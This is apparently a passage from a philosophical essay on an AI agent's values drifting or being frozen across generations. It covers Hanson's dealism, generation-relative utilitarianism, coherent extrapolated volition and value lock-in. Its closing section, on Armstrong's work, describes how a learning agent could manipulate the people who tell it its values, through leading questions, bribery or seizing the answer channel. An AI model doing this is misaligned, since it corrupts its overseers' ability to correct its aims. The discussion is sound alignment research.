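Wei Dai asked whether Hanson's approach meant adding up every logically possible utility function with equal weight. The commenter RobinZ pointed out that this gives no result. For every function u there is another with exactly the opposite preferences, and

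**u(w) + (−u(w)) = 0 for every history w.**

For every possible person who values the wilderness at 10, there is another who values it at minus 10, so P and Q both score 0, as does burning everything to the ground. Wei Dai agreed, and said he had asked the question to show that Hanson's solution was incomplete.

In *Efficient Isn't Moral*, Hanson quotes Adam Ozimek's objection that counting non-existent people would make it society's first priority to bring as many of them as possible into existence, perhaps by mandating pregnancy. The cancellation also answers this objection, because with equal weights, each possible person who would love to exist is offset by one who would hate it.

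Hanson replied to RobinZ that the tie means the rule can't decide between the options, not that the rule is wrong. To break the tie, we would prefer to create the creatures that existing creatures want to exist, and then satisfy the new creatures' preferences too.

But every choice is a tie when all possible people count equally, so any extra weight for existing people would decide everything. If each existing person gets a weight of 1.01 and each merely possible person a weight of 1, the equal parts cancel, leaving 0.01 times the sum of existing people's utilities. That sum ranks futures exactly as U′ does, so the drift and the reason to freeze both return. If the three living people could choose their successors, they could have thirty successors who love the wilderness.

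We could instead weight possible people by how likely they are to exist. Perhaps people who love cities are much more likely to exist than people who hate them, so the two groups' preferences wouldn't cancel out. But the agent's own choices affect who is likely to exist, which brings back the problem with U. A forecast that the agent can't influence would avoid this, but somebody would have to make it on a particular date.

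### What earns weight

Wei Dai thought the word "deal" suggested cooperation more than altruism, and asked why a dealist would give any weight to animals, which have little to offer in return. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that creatures get weight because they have something to offer and also because others with something to offer care about them.

mattnewport thought this supplied the dividing line Hanson had asked for. Chickens can offer him little except their meat and can't threaten him, so he doesn't take their preferences into account. If weights reflect what each party can offer or credibly threaten, he said, the view sounds less like utilitarianism than "might-is-right". Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a person can care a great deal about others however little they help, and still have game-theoretic reasons to do more for those who do help. That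 clears dealists of the charge of selfishness, but it makes the weak depend on how much the strong happen to care.

The thirty have nothing to offer before they are born, so they have weight only because the three care about them. If the three have equal weights, the cities win only if that concern passes the same threshold as under U″. A deal made by the living therefore gives the unborn no more than a freeze would. It could give some living people less, because a destitute person with no friends counts fully under U″ but may have little influence on a deal.

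Trading can help the unborn if some living people care about them much more than others do. In *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, Hanson argues that people with different moral preferences can make moral deals that give each side more of what it morally wants. If only one of the three living people cares about the thirty unborn, she could give the other two her house in return for some building land. How much the thirty receive then depends on how much she can offer the other two.

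The commenter denisbider argued that once an all-powerful friendly AI exists, nobody else can offer it anything or threaten it. He concluded that bargaining weights would no longer apply and that every past, present and potential creature should count equally. His premise is plausible if the AI is powerful enough, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If weight comes from having something to offer and nobody has anything, everyone's weight is zero. Giving every potential creature the same positive weight instead leads back to RobinZ's cancellation.

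Wei Dai expected the AI's values to reflect those of its programmers. As he understood Hanson, if Hanson were the programmer, the AI would weight people by how much they had helped to create it and how much the helpers cared about everyone else. denisbider said this was no different from "might is right". Wei Dai thought a fairer summary would also mention the ability to provide services to others, and he expected Hanson to emphasise this.

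### Caplan's orphans

The economist Bryan Caplan attacked Hanson's standard in a public debate in April 2009. In his opening statement, reprinted in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*, he imagined a world containing only a slave trader, 10,000 orphan slaves, and a millionaire cannibal called Hannibal. The trader wants money and the orphans have none. If the best outcome is the one people will pay the most for, Hannibal should buy all the orphans and eat them. Caplan reported that Hanson accepts such conclusions and says only that he is an adviser helping people get what they want.

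Caplan's other example was a Holocaust that six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 to bring about and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent. The Nazis' offers total $6 trillion and the Jews' $600 billion, so the Holocaust would produce a surplus of $5.4 trillion. Any theory that adds up preferences, including U, can face a case like this.

Hannibal's case is a more specific objection to bargaining weights. Under U, the orphans' wish to live would easily outweigh one man's appetite. Under bargaining weights they lose, only because they can't pay. Hanson's point about moral offence doesn't help them, since nobody else exists to be offended. Unborn people are in much the same position, because they own nothing when the living negotiate.

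Caplan also thought dealism failed as practical advice. In *The Deal Delusion* he argued that people often ignore deals because persuasion, moralising, trickery or bullying gets them more. Hanson replied in *What Is Econ Advice?* that many deals are implicit, as when someone who asks to cut in line offers deference and a return favour. This widens what counts as a deal, but a group that can build the agent alone still has little need to bargain with outsiders.

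### When a deal is a weighted sum

Hanson told mattnewport that the best deals look a lot like maximising a weighted average of the affected parties' utilities. This is partly a mathematical claim. If everyone has a positive weight, the outcome with the highest weighted average is on the Pareto frontier, because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the average.

Conversely, if the set of achievable utilities is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable, then every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum, though some people's weights may be zero. Lotteries can make the set convex if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

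To see how the weights matter, suppose the agent can keep a reserve on part of the land and build cities on the rest. Each of the three values this split at 8, and each of the thirty values it at 9. If each later person has a weight of 1 and each present person a weight of *k*, the scores are:

- **Wilderness:** 30*k*
- **Cities:** 300
- **Split:** 24*k* + 270

The split wins whenever *k* is between 1.25 and 45. But if everyone dislikes half-measures and values the split at only 4, it scores 12*k* + 120 and doesn't win at any weight. Both sides would do better to toss a coin for all the land, which gives everyone an expected 5. The toss scores 15*k* + 150, halfway between the scores for wilderness and cities, so it never beats both. At best it ties with both, when *k* is 10.

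Wei Dai disagreed with Hanson and linked to a counterexample. He had already published two cases of this kind in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008). In one, an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or taking half the universe each.

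Suppose an AI that wants staples and an AI that wants paperclips consider merging into a new AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. The new AI would have a 70% chance of success with staples and a 65% chance with paperclips. It would always choose staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. The paperclip AI might accept a coin toss between the two goals, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both goals. Changing the weights on the two utilities can at most make the new AI indifferent between them. The two AIs could toss the coin first and then build an AI with the winner's goal, though the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

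In Dai's other case, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs $1, which is worth 2 units of utility if spent elsewhere, and each AI values the contents at 3. Each is 90% sure of a different combination because they started from different beliefs. Acting separately, each expects 2.7 units from trying its guess, so both try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying it, and leave the safe alone. The two AIs foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

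Two generations can differ in their beliefs as well as their preferences. So even if everyone agreed on the weights, an agent maximising a single weighted sum of their utilities might reject a bargain that both generations would accept.

### Can the dead and the unborn make deals?

A reader of *Efficient Isn't Moral* objected that the dead have no wants and can't take part in deals. If we find a mutually beneficial bargain with people only after they have died, only the living can gain from it. An arrangement that gave the living more and the dead less would then be better still.

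This is persuasive for bargains that we invent after someone has died, but less so for promises made to her while she was alive. Suppose a woman drains a field for her nephew, and he promises to keep her orchard after she dies. If everyone expected heirs to break such promises, fewer people would drain fields. Each generation can therefore have a reason to keep its promises to the previous one, so that the next will do the same. If each generation loses 2 by keeping its promises and gains 5 from the confidence that others will keep theirs, it is better off by 3 for as long as the practice continues.

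The unborn can't negotiate or make promises. *Dealism* (2017), a blog post defending a view similar to Hanson's, says that we have only tiny incentives to include people born millions of years from now, because we cooperate with them so little. It also concedes that if slaves in 1800 had too little influence to bargain their way out, dealism offered no workable way to abolish slavery then. But it adds that people with no direct interest in slavery helped runaways, and that the cost of runaways eroded support for slavery. The unborn also have to rely on other people to act for them.

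In *Who Should Exist?*, Hanson proposes that a merely possible creature should exist if it would want to exist once it did and can pay for itself. Another blog post, *Hanson* (2010), quotes his list of ways to recover the cost of creating such a creature, which includes debt, gratitude, shared goals and slavery.

This test treats the 1,000 engineered people in the third future (R) differently from U. If each costs 5 to create, none of them should exist if each gives back 4 through work, however content they would be, and all of them should if each gives back 6. But the factory designs the creature and can ensure it would want to exist, so the payment is the only real test left. Hanson expects most new creatures to own little beyond their cost and to be controlled by whoever can get the most market value from them. If a creature accepts these terms because its maker built it to, its acceptance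 isn't the result of bargaining.

### The date of the bargain

An agent could still work out what the thirty would accept if they were able to negotiate. In the earlier example, the three value the split at 8 each and the thirty value it at 9 each. Suppose that without a deal, the three have some chance of making the wilderness permanent, and that if they fail, the thirty will build their cities. The three do better with the split if that chance is below 80%, and the thirty do better with it if the chance is above 10%, so both sides gain from a deal when the chance is between 10% and 80%.

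Once the agent can reliably freeze its function, the three can get the full 10 without a deal, so they have no reason to settle for 8. If the three die before a freeze, the thirty can get their 10 in the same way. The same people with the same preferences could therefore end up with wilderness, cities or a split, depending on when someone measures their bargaining power.

Hanson's scope settles one part of Wei Dai's problem, because under it being born after T0 is no reason to exclude someone. But inclusion doesn't guarantee anyone a particular weight. If weight depends on power, someone has to choose when to measure power, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of T0. Averaging power over all dates would avoid choosing one, but we would then have to decide how much each generation's power should count, and the generations can't settle that by bargaining with the power they have.

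## Letting each generation judge by its own standard

We found no way, through bargaining, to weigh generations that all of them could accept, but a relativist about value doesn't need one. Relativists think that what is best depends on which generation is judging, much as which countries are foreign depends on where the speaker lives. The wilderness (P) is better by the standard of the three people alive now, and the cities (Q) are better by the standard of the thirty who live later. Neither judgment is a mistake, so U′ gives the right ranking at each date and we don't need to correct its drift.

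In population ethics, presentism is the view that only people alive at the time of a choice count in it. U′ applies presentism to preferences. The strict version is hard to believe, because under it someone who buries a bomb with a 150-year timer harms nobody who counts on the day she buries it. A milder relativist can give some weight to later people, but less than to the living.

### Parents deciding on a second child

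The economist Partha Dasgupta developed a milder view of this kind, which he later called generation-relative utilitarianism. He models each generation on a couple deciding whether to have children. They maximise a weighted sum of well-being that gives less weight to a child they might have than to themselves and their existing children. Once the child is born, she counts the same as the rest of the family, and the parents know this beforehand.

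John Broome examines the theory in his half of *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton, 1994). In one of his cases, parents with one child could have a second and then divide their resources equally or unequally. Their choice affects no one else. The table uses Broome's figures for the children's well-being, and the weights of 0.2 and 0.5 are only examples.

| | One child | Two children, unequal shares | Two children, equal shares |
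|---|---|---|---|
| First child's well-being | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Second child's well-being | – | 1 | 4 |
| Total before the birth, second child at 0.2 | 5 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Total before the birth, second child at 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Total after the birth | – | 7 | 8 |

Dasgupta has the parents choose in two steps rather than just pick the highest number in their row. They first compare options that contain the same people, counting all of those people equally. Equal shares beat unequal shares by 8 to 7, so they rule out the unequal division. They then use their own weights to choose between having one child and having two with equal shares. At a weight of 0.5 they should have the second child, since 6 is more than 5, but at 0.2 they shouldn't. The answer changes at a weight of 0.25.

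Suppose a lawyer offers to fix the shares in an irrevocable trust before the parents conceive the child. Unequal shares score highest in both rows by the parents' own weights. At 0.2, the offer gives them a reason to have a child they would otherwise have decided against, because the trust guarantees that she will get 1 and her sibling 6. Dasgupta's procedure excludes that option. He never says outright what parents should do if they could settle the shares in advance, but Broome's impression is that he would favour equal ones.

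In the wilderness example, the same procedure counts everyone equally when the agent compares P and Q, because both contain the same thirty-three people, and Q wins by 300 to 30. The lower weight for unborn people applies only when the options contain different people, as when the agent could instead create the 1,000 engineered people (R). But it shrinks the scores of Q and R in the same proportion, so R still beats Q at any weight above zero. Giving unborn people less weight therefore doesn't block the shortcut that led Wei Dai to U′.

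### Neutral about making happy people

Much of the appeal of these views comes from a common intuition. Suppose a couple could have a happy child but would rather not. Few people think they act wrongly, and most don't see the happiness the child would have had as any reason to have the child. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The neutrality has limits, since nearly everyone thinks it bad to create someone whose life would be full of suffering.

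Narveson gave two arguments for the intuition. The first is that one history is better than another only if it is better for someone, and existing isn't better for a person than never existing. The second is that we owe our duties to particular people, so a couple who have no child haven't failed anyone.

Much practical reasoning relies on the intuition. When economists value safer roads, they count the people whose lives the roads save. Broome knew of no economist who also counted the children and grandchildren those people go on to have, although these descendants may greatly outnumber the people saved.

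To state the intuition exactly, Broome formulates what he calls the constituency principle. Take two histories with the same people, except that one also contains an extra person who has a good life. To rank the two, we look only at the people found in both histories, who form the constituency. If one history is better for them, it is the better history, and if they fare equally well in each, the two histories are equally good. He then compares three histories:

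- **A:** A couple have no child.
- **B:** They have a child with a well-being of 1.
- **C:** They have the same child with a well-being of 2.

Both levels make for a good life, and everyone else fares equally well in all three histories. The child doesn't exist in A, so she isn't in the constituency when we compare A with B or A with C. The principle therefore implies that B and C are each exactly as good as A, and so exactly as good as each other. But the child exists in both B and C and is better off in C, so the principle also implies that C is better than B, which is a contradiction.

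The philosopher Larry Temkin would avoid this problem by denying that betterness is transitive, because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. Broome answers that "better" is the comparative of "good", and the comparative of any property is transitive. "To the left of" isn't transitive for people sitting around a table, but it isn't the comparative of a property, since there is no leftness that one person has more of than another.

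### Conditional and relative betterness

Most people think it doesn't matter whether the childless couple have the child, but that if they do, they should give her the better life. Broome tries to express this by treating well-being as good only on condition that the person exists. He takes the idea from Bernard Williams's discussion of why anyone has a reason to go on living. Someone might want good health if she lives but not care whether she lives. The Epicureans thought of pleasure this way, as good for the living but not a reason to stay alive.

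On this approach, the childless couple should choose A or C and never B, which is sensible. The approach fails for the parents who already have a child. Having a second child with unequal shares is better than stopping at one, because the first child gets 6 instead of 5. Equal shares are better than unequal ones, because the total is higher and the division is fairer. But stopping at one is better than equal shares, because the first child gets 5 instead of 4. Whatever the parents choose, another option is better, so Broome gives up the idea.

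Dasgupta's theory avoids this circle by making betterness relative to a population, which gives each population a single consistent ranking. Broome objects to the theory's justification, which is that members of a community, such as a family, have special claims on one another and that potential people are outsiders. To match the intuition of neutrality, outsiders would need a weight of zero, and Broome thinks it very implausible that any community could justifiably ignore them. He also thinks the comparison to outsiders misrepresents the intuition, because it treats the unborn child as someone waiting to be let in, whose interest may be outweighed by the family's. According to the intuition, she has no interest in being created.

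Broome's other objection is to the step that protects the second child from the trust. Under that step, the parents ought to prefer equal shares even though unequal shares are better by their own weights. The standard of the enlarged family therefore has what he calls "direct moral force" over the parents before the child exists. He can't see what it means to call unequal shares better relative to the parents if they ought not to act on that ranking.

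A relativist can reply that the parents' ranking still determines whether they have the child. But in the wilderness example, a freeze concerns how to treat thirty people who will exist whether the agent chooses P or Q, and Dasgupta's own procedure sets aside the present generation's ranking in such cases.

### When a neutral addition cancels a harm

Adam Morton, who wrote the other half of the 1994 paper, saw no formal problem with neutrality as long as some histories are incomparable in value. Having the child is then neither better nor worse than not having her, but the two aren't equally good either. If A is incomparable with both B and C, C can be better than B without contradiction. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French, may have faced a choice between incomparable options.

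In 2005, Broome argued that this makes neutrality "greedy". To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose that adding a person at any level of well-being between 1 and 8 is neutral.

- **First history:** A man has a well-being of 8.
- **Second history:** He still has 8, and an extra woman has 3.
- **Third history:** He has 6 and she has 7.

The third history is better than the second, since it has more total well-being and divides it more equally. The second is no worse than the first, because adding the woman is neutral. So the third is no worse than the first either. Yet the third ought to be worse than the first, because the man is harmed in it and a neutral addition should not cancel that harm.

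On a larger scale the result is absurd. Global warming will kill huge numbers of people, but it will also change who is born and how many people ever live, and those changes will continue indefinitely. If these changes are neutral in this greedy way, they will probably neutralize the badness of the deaths, and we would have to call global warming neutral. Broome concludes that there is at most one level of well-being at which adding someone is neutral, as on the critical-level view. He allows that neutrality might still hold as a claim about responsibility. Perhaps a couple do nothing wrong by remaining childless, even if having a child would make the world better.

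That weaker claim would excuse an agent that declines to create the engineered people, but it doesn't support ignoring the thirty, because neutrality is about adding people and choosing P over Q doesn't prevent anyone from being born.

### Doing what you will have reason to undo

As noted earlier, Broome objects that if values change with the present, a government can rightly adopt a policy that it knows it will later rightly condemn. In a 2005 paper, he adds that the later standard may require you to undo the act if you can, yet relativism still implies that you should go ahead today. He finds this "most implausible". For example, an agent with U′ might spend years planting trees in the wilderness, knowing that it would later be right to cut them down.

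Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, replies that a charge of inconsistency applies only to attitudes within one unified outlook. If you believe something and I deny it, neither of us is inconsistent. A society consists of different people at different times, with different loyalties, so he sees no general reason for its rankings to agree over time.

This is a good defence of a parliament whose members change, but a weaker one of Wei Dai's agent, a single decision-maker that plants the trees expecting to cut them down. The agent's designers could say that it acts for a changing public, like a civil servant who builds a road for one government and closes it for the next. But a civil servant who arranged to serve her first minister forever would be abusing her position. If the agent is this kind of servant, it aims to serve each generation in turn, which is different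 from maximising today's U′.

Mogensen also defends an analogy that Broome rejected, between closeness in time and closeness in a family. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status, and people could favour their children over remote descendants in the same way. He extends this to humanity as a whole with an example in which one mother's son, another mother's daughter and a stranger are drowning. The mothers can save two of the three, but only by working together. Together they have most reason to save their own children, although neither mother alone has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Everyone now alive may likewise have a shared reason to care more about the next generation than about later ones.

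Partiality of this kind adds to the concern we owe everybody, so a distant descendant shouldn't count for less than a stranger alive today. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would break this rule unless we also valued one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He thinks such limits largely stop applying when humanity decides as a whole. Even then, his argument gives the next generation the greatest concern, whereas U′ gives no weight to members of that generation who are not yet born.

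### Robust Temporalism and the inflexible charter

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends a stronger view, Robust Temporalism, on which nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines a woman trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he asked thought she should save the 5,000. Lloyd suggests that people close together in time share a moral burden because they can influence many of the same future events, and that this shared burden may create special obligations, as friendship does.

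If the duty weakened by a constant percentage each year, it would eventually be better to save one person today than a billion in the remote future. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible, so he holds that the weight of later lives levels off above zero. This leads to time inconsistency, where the ranking of two options changes as time passes. Suppose a life counts for 1 now, 0.8 in ten years, 0.6 in fifty and 0.57 in sixty. Today, saving 115 people in sixty years is better than saving 100 people in fifty, by about 66 to 60. Fifty years later, by the same weights, saving the 100 is better, by 100 to 92.

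Lloyd defends this reversal by imagining a morally perfect man who sets up a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist, so he wants it to fund a museum of ancient Mesopotamia. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher, whose work will have the stronger claim on him. He can write a flexible charter or one that commits the money to the museum forever. Lloyd thinks he has some reason to choose the inflexible charter now, even though it will stop him from acting on his later obligations. A promise to his wife might serve the same purpose. He may also have a "meta-obligation" to remain able to meet his obligations throughout his life, so it may be best to reserve part of the money for the museum and leave the rest uncommitted.

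The story makes the reversal more believable, but it also makes binding oneself look reasonable. The husband commits only his own money, and his second wife can raise funds elsewhere. The agent's freeze, however, is an inflexible charter for everything it controls, and the thirty have nowhere else to go.

Lloyd's view also differs greatly from U′ in the weight it gives later people. He discusses a survey by Shane Frederick in which the median respondent was indifferent between saving 100 lives this year and 324 lives a century from now. That answer implies a weight of about 0.31 for each later life, though Lloyd warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single study. If the same weight applied to preferences, the thirty would contribute about 93 to Q, against the three people's 30 for P. An agent that discounted this much would have no reason to freeze the wilderness.

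### What a relativist should do when offered a lock-in

Suppose, though, that the agent does use U′, and someone offers to freeze its utility function. If only present value guides its action, it should accept, because P is better by today's standard. That Q will be better by a later standard gives it no reason to refuse. Moral relativism alone doesn't imply that nobody should impose their morality on others, though people sometimes argue that it does. That conclusion also requires a rule against imposing. A relativist who objects to the freeze likewise needs a further principle.

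Lloyd's meta-obligation is a candidate, and it would favour freezing only part of the land. But it concerns the agent's ability to meet its own later obligations, whereas the thirty object that other people have decided for them.

Dasgupta's rule counts everyone equally when the options contain the same people, which would protect the thirty. But it also makes the agent favour Q from the beginning, while the three are still alive. Whenever the same people will exist whatever the agent does, the rule ranks the options as U does, so the present generation no longer judges by its own standard.

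The principle that best fits the view is that the people alive at a given time have the authority to decide what happens during that time, but not what happens afterwards. An agent that follows this principle keeps the wilderness for the three and lets the thirty build their cities. This is the standing aim from the reply to Mitchell Porter. An agent with this aim refuses the freeze and is time-consistent, so Broome's objection no longer applies. The parents should turn down the trust and decide the shares when the second child is there to count equally.

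Anyone who adopts this principle gives up thorough relativism, because the principle binds every generation, including any that reject it. The principle also allows the three to influence how the thirty will use their authority, by raising them to love the wilderness.

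## Leaving values open to revision

If each generation governs its own time, the three keep their wilderness (P) and the thirty build their cities (Q), and neither group has to ask whether it wants the right thing. But people sometimes decide that their earlier aims were mistaken, as many Americans did about opposing interracial marriage. Designers who expect more changes like this could give the agent a procedure for finding and revising aims instead of a fixed set of aims.

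### What people would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and "extrapolation" for working that out from what we know about Fred.

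For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should start from what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up longer together. Knowing more resolves the diamond example. Being more the people we wished we were matters in a second example, where Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition. He includes growing up together because people form their values in company, and a version of you who made every decision alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

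The agent acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A wish carries less weight if it is hard to predict, if it contradicts itself, or if the actual person would find it hard to understand. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the agent to give more weight to "no" than to "yes". If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, the agent shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, it should leave their options open.

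In the wilderness example, extrapolation can change the result. U″ favours the cities only if the three care enough about what the thirty will want. If all three care equally, this requires a weight above 1/30. If they would pass that threshold only after learning more and thinking longer, U″ favours the wilderness, but an agent that follows their extrapolated wishes builds the cities. If the three would end up disagreeing, the agent leaves the choice open and the thirty can decide for themselves. But if all three would still fall below the threshold, the thirty are no better off than under U″.

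### Why it starts with the living

Yudkowsky starts from everyone alive when the agent begins its work. He recognised that the trillions of lives to come might seem to matter far more than the six billion people alive in 2004, but he thought that those six billion "carry the seed complexity". An agent can learn what makes a future worth having only from minds that already exist, because the unborn have no minds to examine.

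Future people enter Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition indirectly. Living people have wishes about their descendants, and the extrapolation is supposed to run far enough ahead to find practices that we would later see as crimes. The extrapolated wishes can also change the procedure. Yudkowsky would leave it to the majority's volition whether chimpanzees should have a say in the next round, and future people could be admitted in the same way. He added on the SL4 mailing list that the result might even be a decision to write something other than a friendly AI.

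Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, defends this starting group against larger ones. Adding animals or the dead at the start might be an irreversible mistake, while the extrapolated living can always add them later. The page admits that this argument would equally justify starting with only the people who built the agent. It therefore relies on a further reason, that "everyone now alive" is a simple group that people could agree on without fighting over who gets to rule, since the dead can't object to being left out.

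The unborn won't complain either, so this reason leaves them in the same position as Hanson's bargaining does. Arbital includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, partly because they will be present in the future that the agent shapes. The thirty will also be present in that future. A reader commenting on the page imagines a mother of many children who demands weight for future generations, and others who want it for the dead or the rich. The reader doubts that any of these groups is the obvious one to agree on.

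People who are left out can also be included later only if those already included want it. Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and a majority that didn't care about future people could exclude them just as easily. He refused to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the procedure, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He preferred a possible final check by a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and stop the agent but couldn't edit the outcome.

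Arbital suggests a more elaborate check. The agent works out everyone's extrapolated wishes, then checks whether the project's contributors would accept the result as a whole, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they wouldn't, the agent tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the agent shuts down. This could save the thirty from an indifferent majority if the contributors would care about them.

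### Letting people do the reflecting

Alternatively, real people could do the thinking, over a period long enough for many generations to take part. Toby Ord discusses this "long reflection" in *The Precipice* (2020). *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes it as humanity first securing itself against existential catastrophe and then deliberating about what to do with the universe. The thirty would join the discussion once they were born. With Yudkowsky's procedure, an agent could instead work out the answer from the minds of the three before the thirty were born.

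The philosopher William MacAskill argued for keeping the future open in this way in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly at it, and that locking in today's best guesses could permanently entrench errors we can't yet see. People can also lock in values deliberately, and his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives examples of groups that entrenched their values by destroying their rivals. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe.

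In *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill complains that almost nobody has described what should follow superintelligence. He proposes a society that is at very low risk of catastrophe, lets many moral views flourish, keeps many futures possible, and makes its major decisions reflectively. Such a society would be in a good position to choose its long-run future, which MacAskill leaves open.

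Reflection is more attractive if people who start with different values would end up agreeing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether they would. The essay starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available, but warns against concluding that we will almost certainly miss that range. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that people would have to be right as well as agree, and want to act on their conclusions.

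The comparison with flight leaves out that engineers could learn of their errors from crashes, whereas a society with mistaken values may run smoothly. Past moral progress often depended on mistreated people who objected, but designers may be able to create digital minds that approve of however others treat them. Small initial differences can also grow with more reflection, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions get farther apart the longer they walk.

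### Could anyone fix aims for good?

Keeping values open to revision matters less if nobody could lock them in. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues attribute the instability of past states to foreign intervention, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all four causes. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

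They first argue that an institution could store its values exactly. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined, but an institution could preserve whole minds and consult them about new cases. Extra copies protect against damage. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of getting a given bit wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and adding more copies makes errors much rarer still.

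The institution also has to keep acting on those values. It could replace human officials with AI systems and, in doubtful cases, restart an original copy of the AI that later experience hadn't changed. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are less sure that an AI's values can be kept from drifting than that information can be preserved. They don't claim that people will choose to build such an institution.

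An institution that keeps doing philosophy may change its values. If careful thinkers all converge on the same values, institutions that started with different ones will end up similar, and only an institution that refused to think about some questions could preserve its differences forever. It might have to ban any reasoning that could change its values, and the people living under it would lose that reasoning too.

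Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, turns from whether lock-in is possible to how likely it is. Besides institutions run by AI, he discusses rulers who never die, parents who choose their children's values, and people who edit their own minds, such as a religious zealot who might make himself unable to doubt. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely possible outcomes range from good to bad) to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal estimate, so it is better evidence of how seriously he takes lock-in than of how likely lock-in is.

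MacAskill also argues that nobody needs permanent control at the start. A government that can hold power for ten years might use them to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure forty. But longer terms aren't enough if each carries the same risk. With a 10% chance of losing power in each term, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten terms. If the risk halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The argument therefore depends on whether technology would keep reducing the risk. He thinks it would, because rulers could predict threats, prevent rebellion, and eventually have no new inventions left to fear.

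Such a regime might not look oppressive. MacAskill expects a future dictator to design a population that supports him, which would make surveillance unnecessary. Those people would say no if asked whether they wanted their values opened to revision again.

### Why an agent that learns will steer

An agent that is supposed to learn its aims has its own reasons to interfere with the answer. Everitt and colleagues noted that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to stop learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examines whether a different design avoids this. His agent treats the correct utility function as an unknown fact and ranks actions by a single fixed rule:

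**value of an action = the sum, over possible worlds, of (the probability of that world given the action) × (the average utility of that world, weighting each candidate function by its chance of being correct there).**

In an example taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks there is a 50% chance that only cakes have value and a 50% chance that only deaths do. Before acting, it can ask which is right.

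An agent that judges everything by its present half-and-half values won't ask. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5 by those values. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. The corrected rule judges each world by the answer the agent gets there. One cake is then worth 1 if the answer is "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 if the answer is "death". Asking is worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

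The trouble returns if the agent works out beforehand that the answer would be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would give up as much as 1.5 to get confirmation. Armstrong lists ways a clever agent could get a convenient answer: questioning people when they are tired, asking leading questions, bribing them, or taking over the channel through which the answers arrive.

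He proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the agent's expected probability that a utility function is correct. The agent can still learn, moving from 50% to certainty that a function is correct, but only if it thought beforehand that it was equally likely to become certain the function was wrong. An agent that knows the answer would be "cake" must already be certain of "cake", so it gains nothing by not asking.

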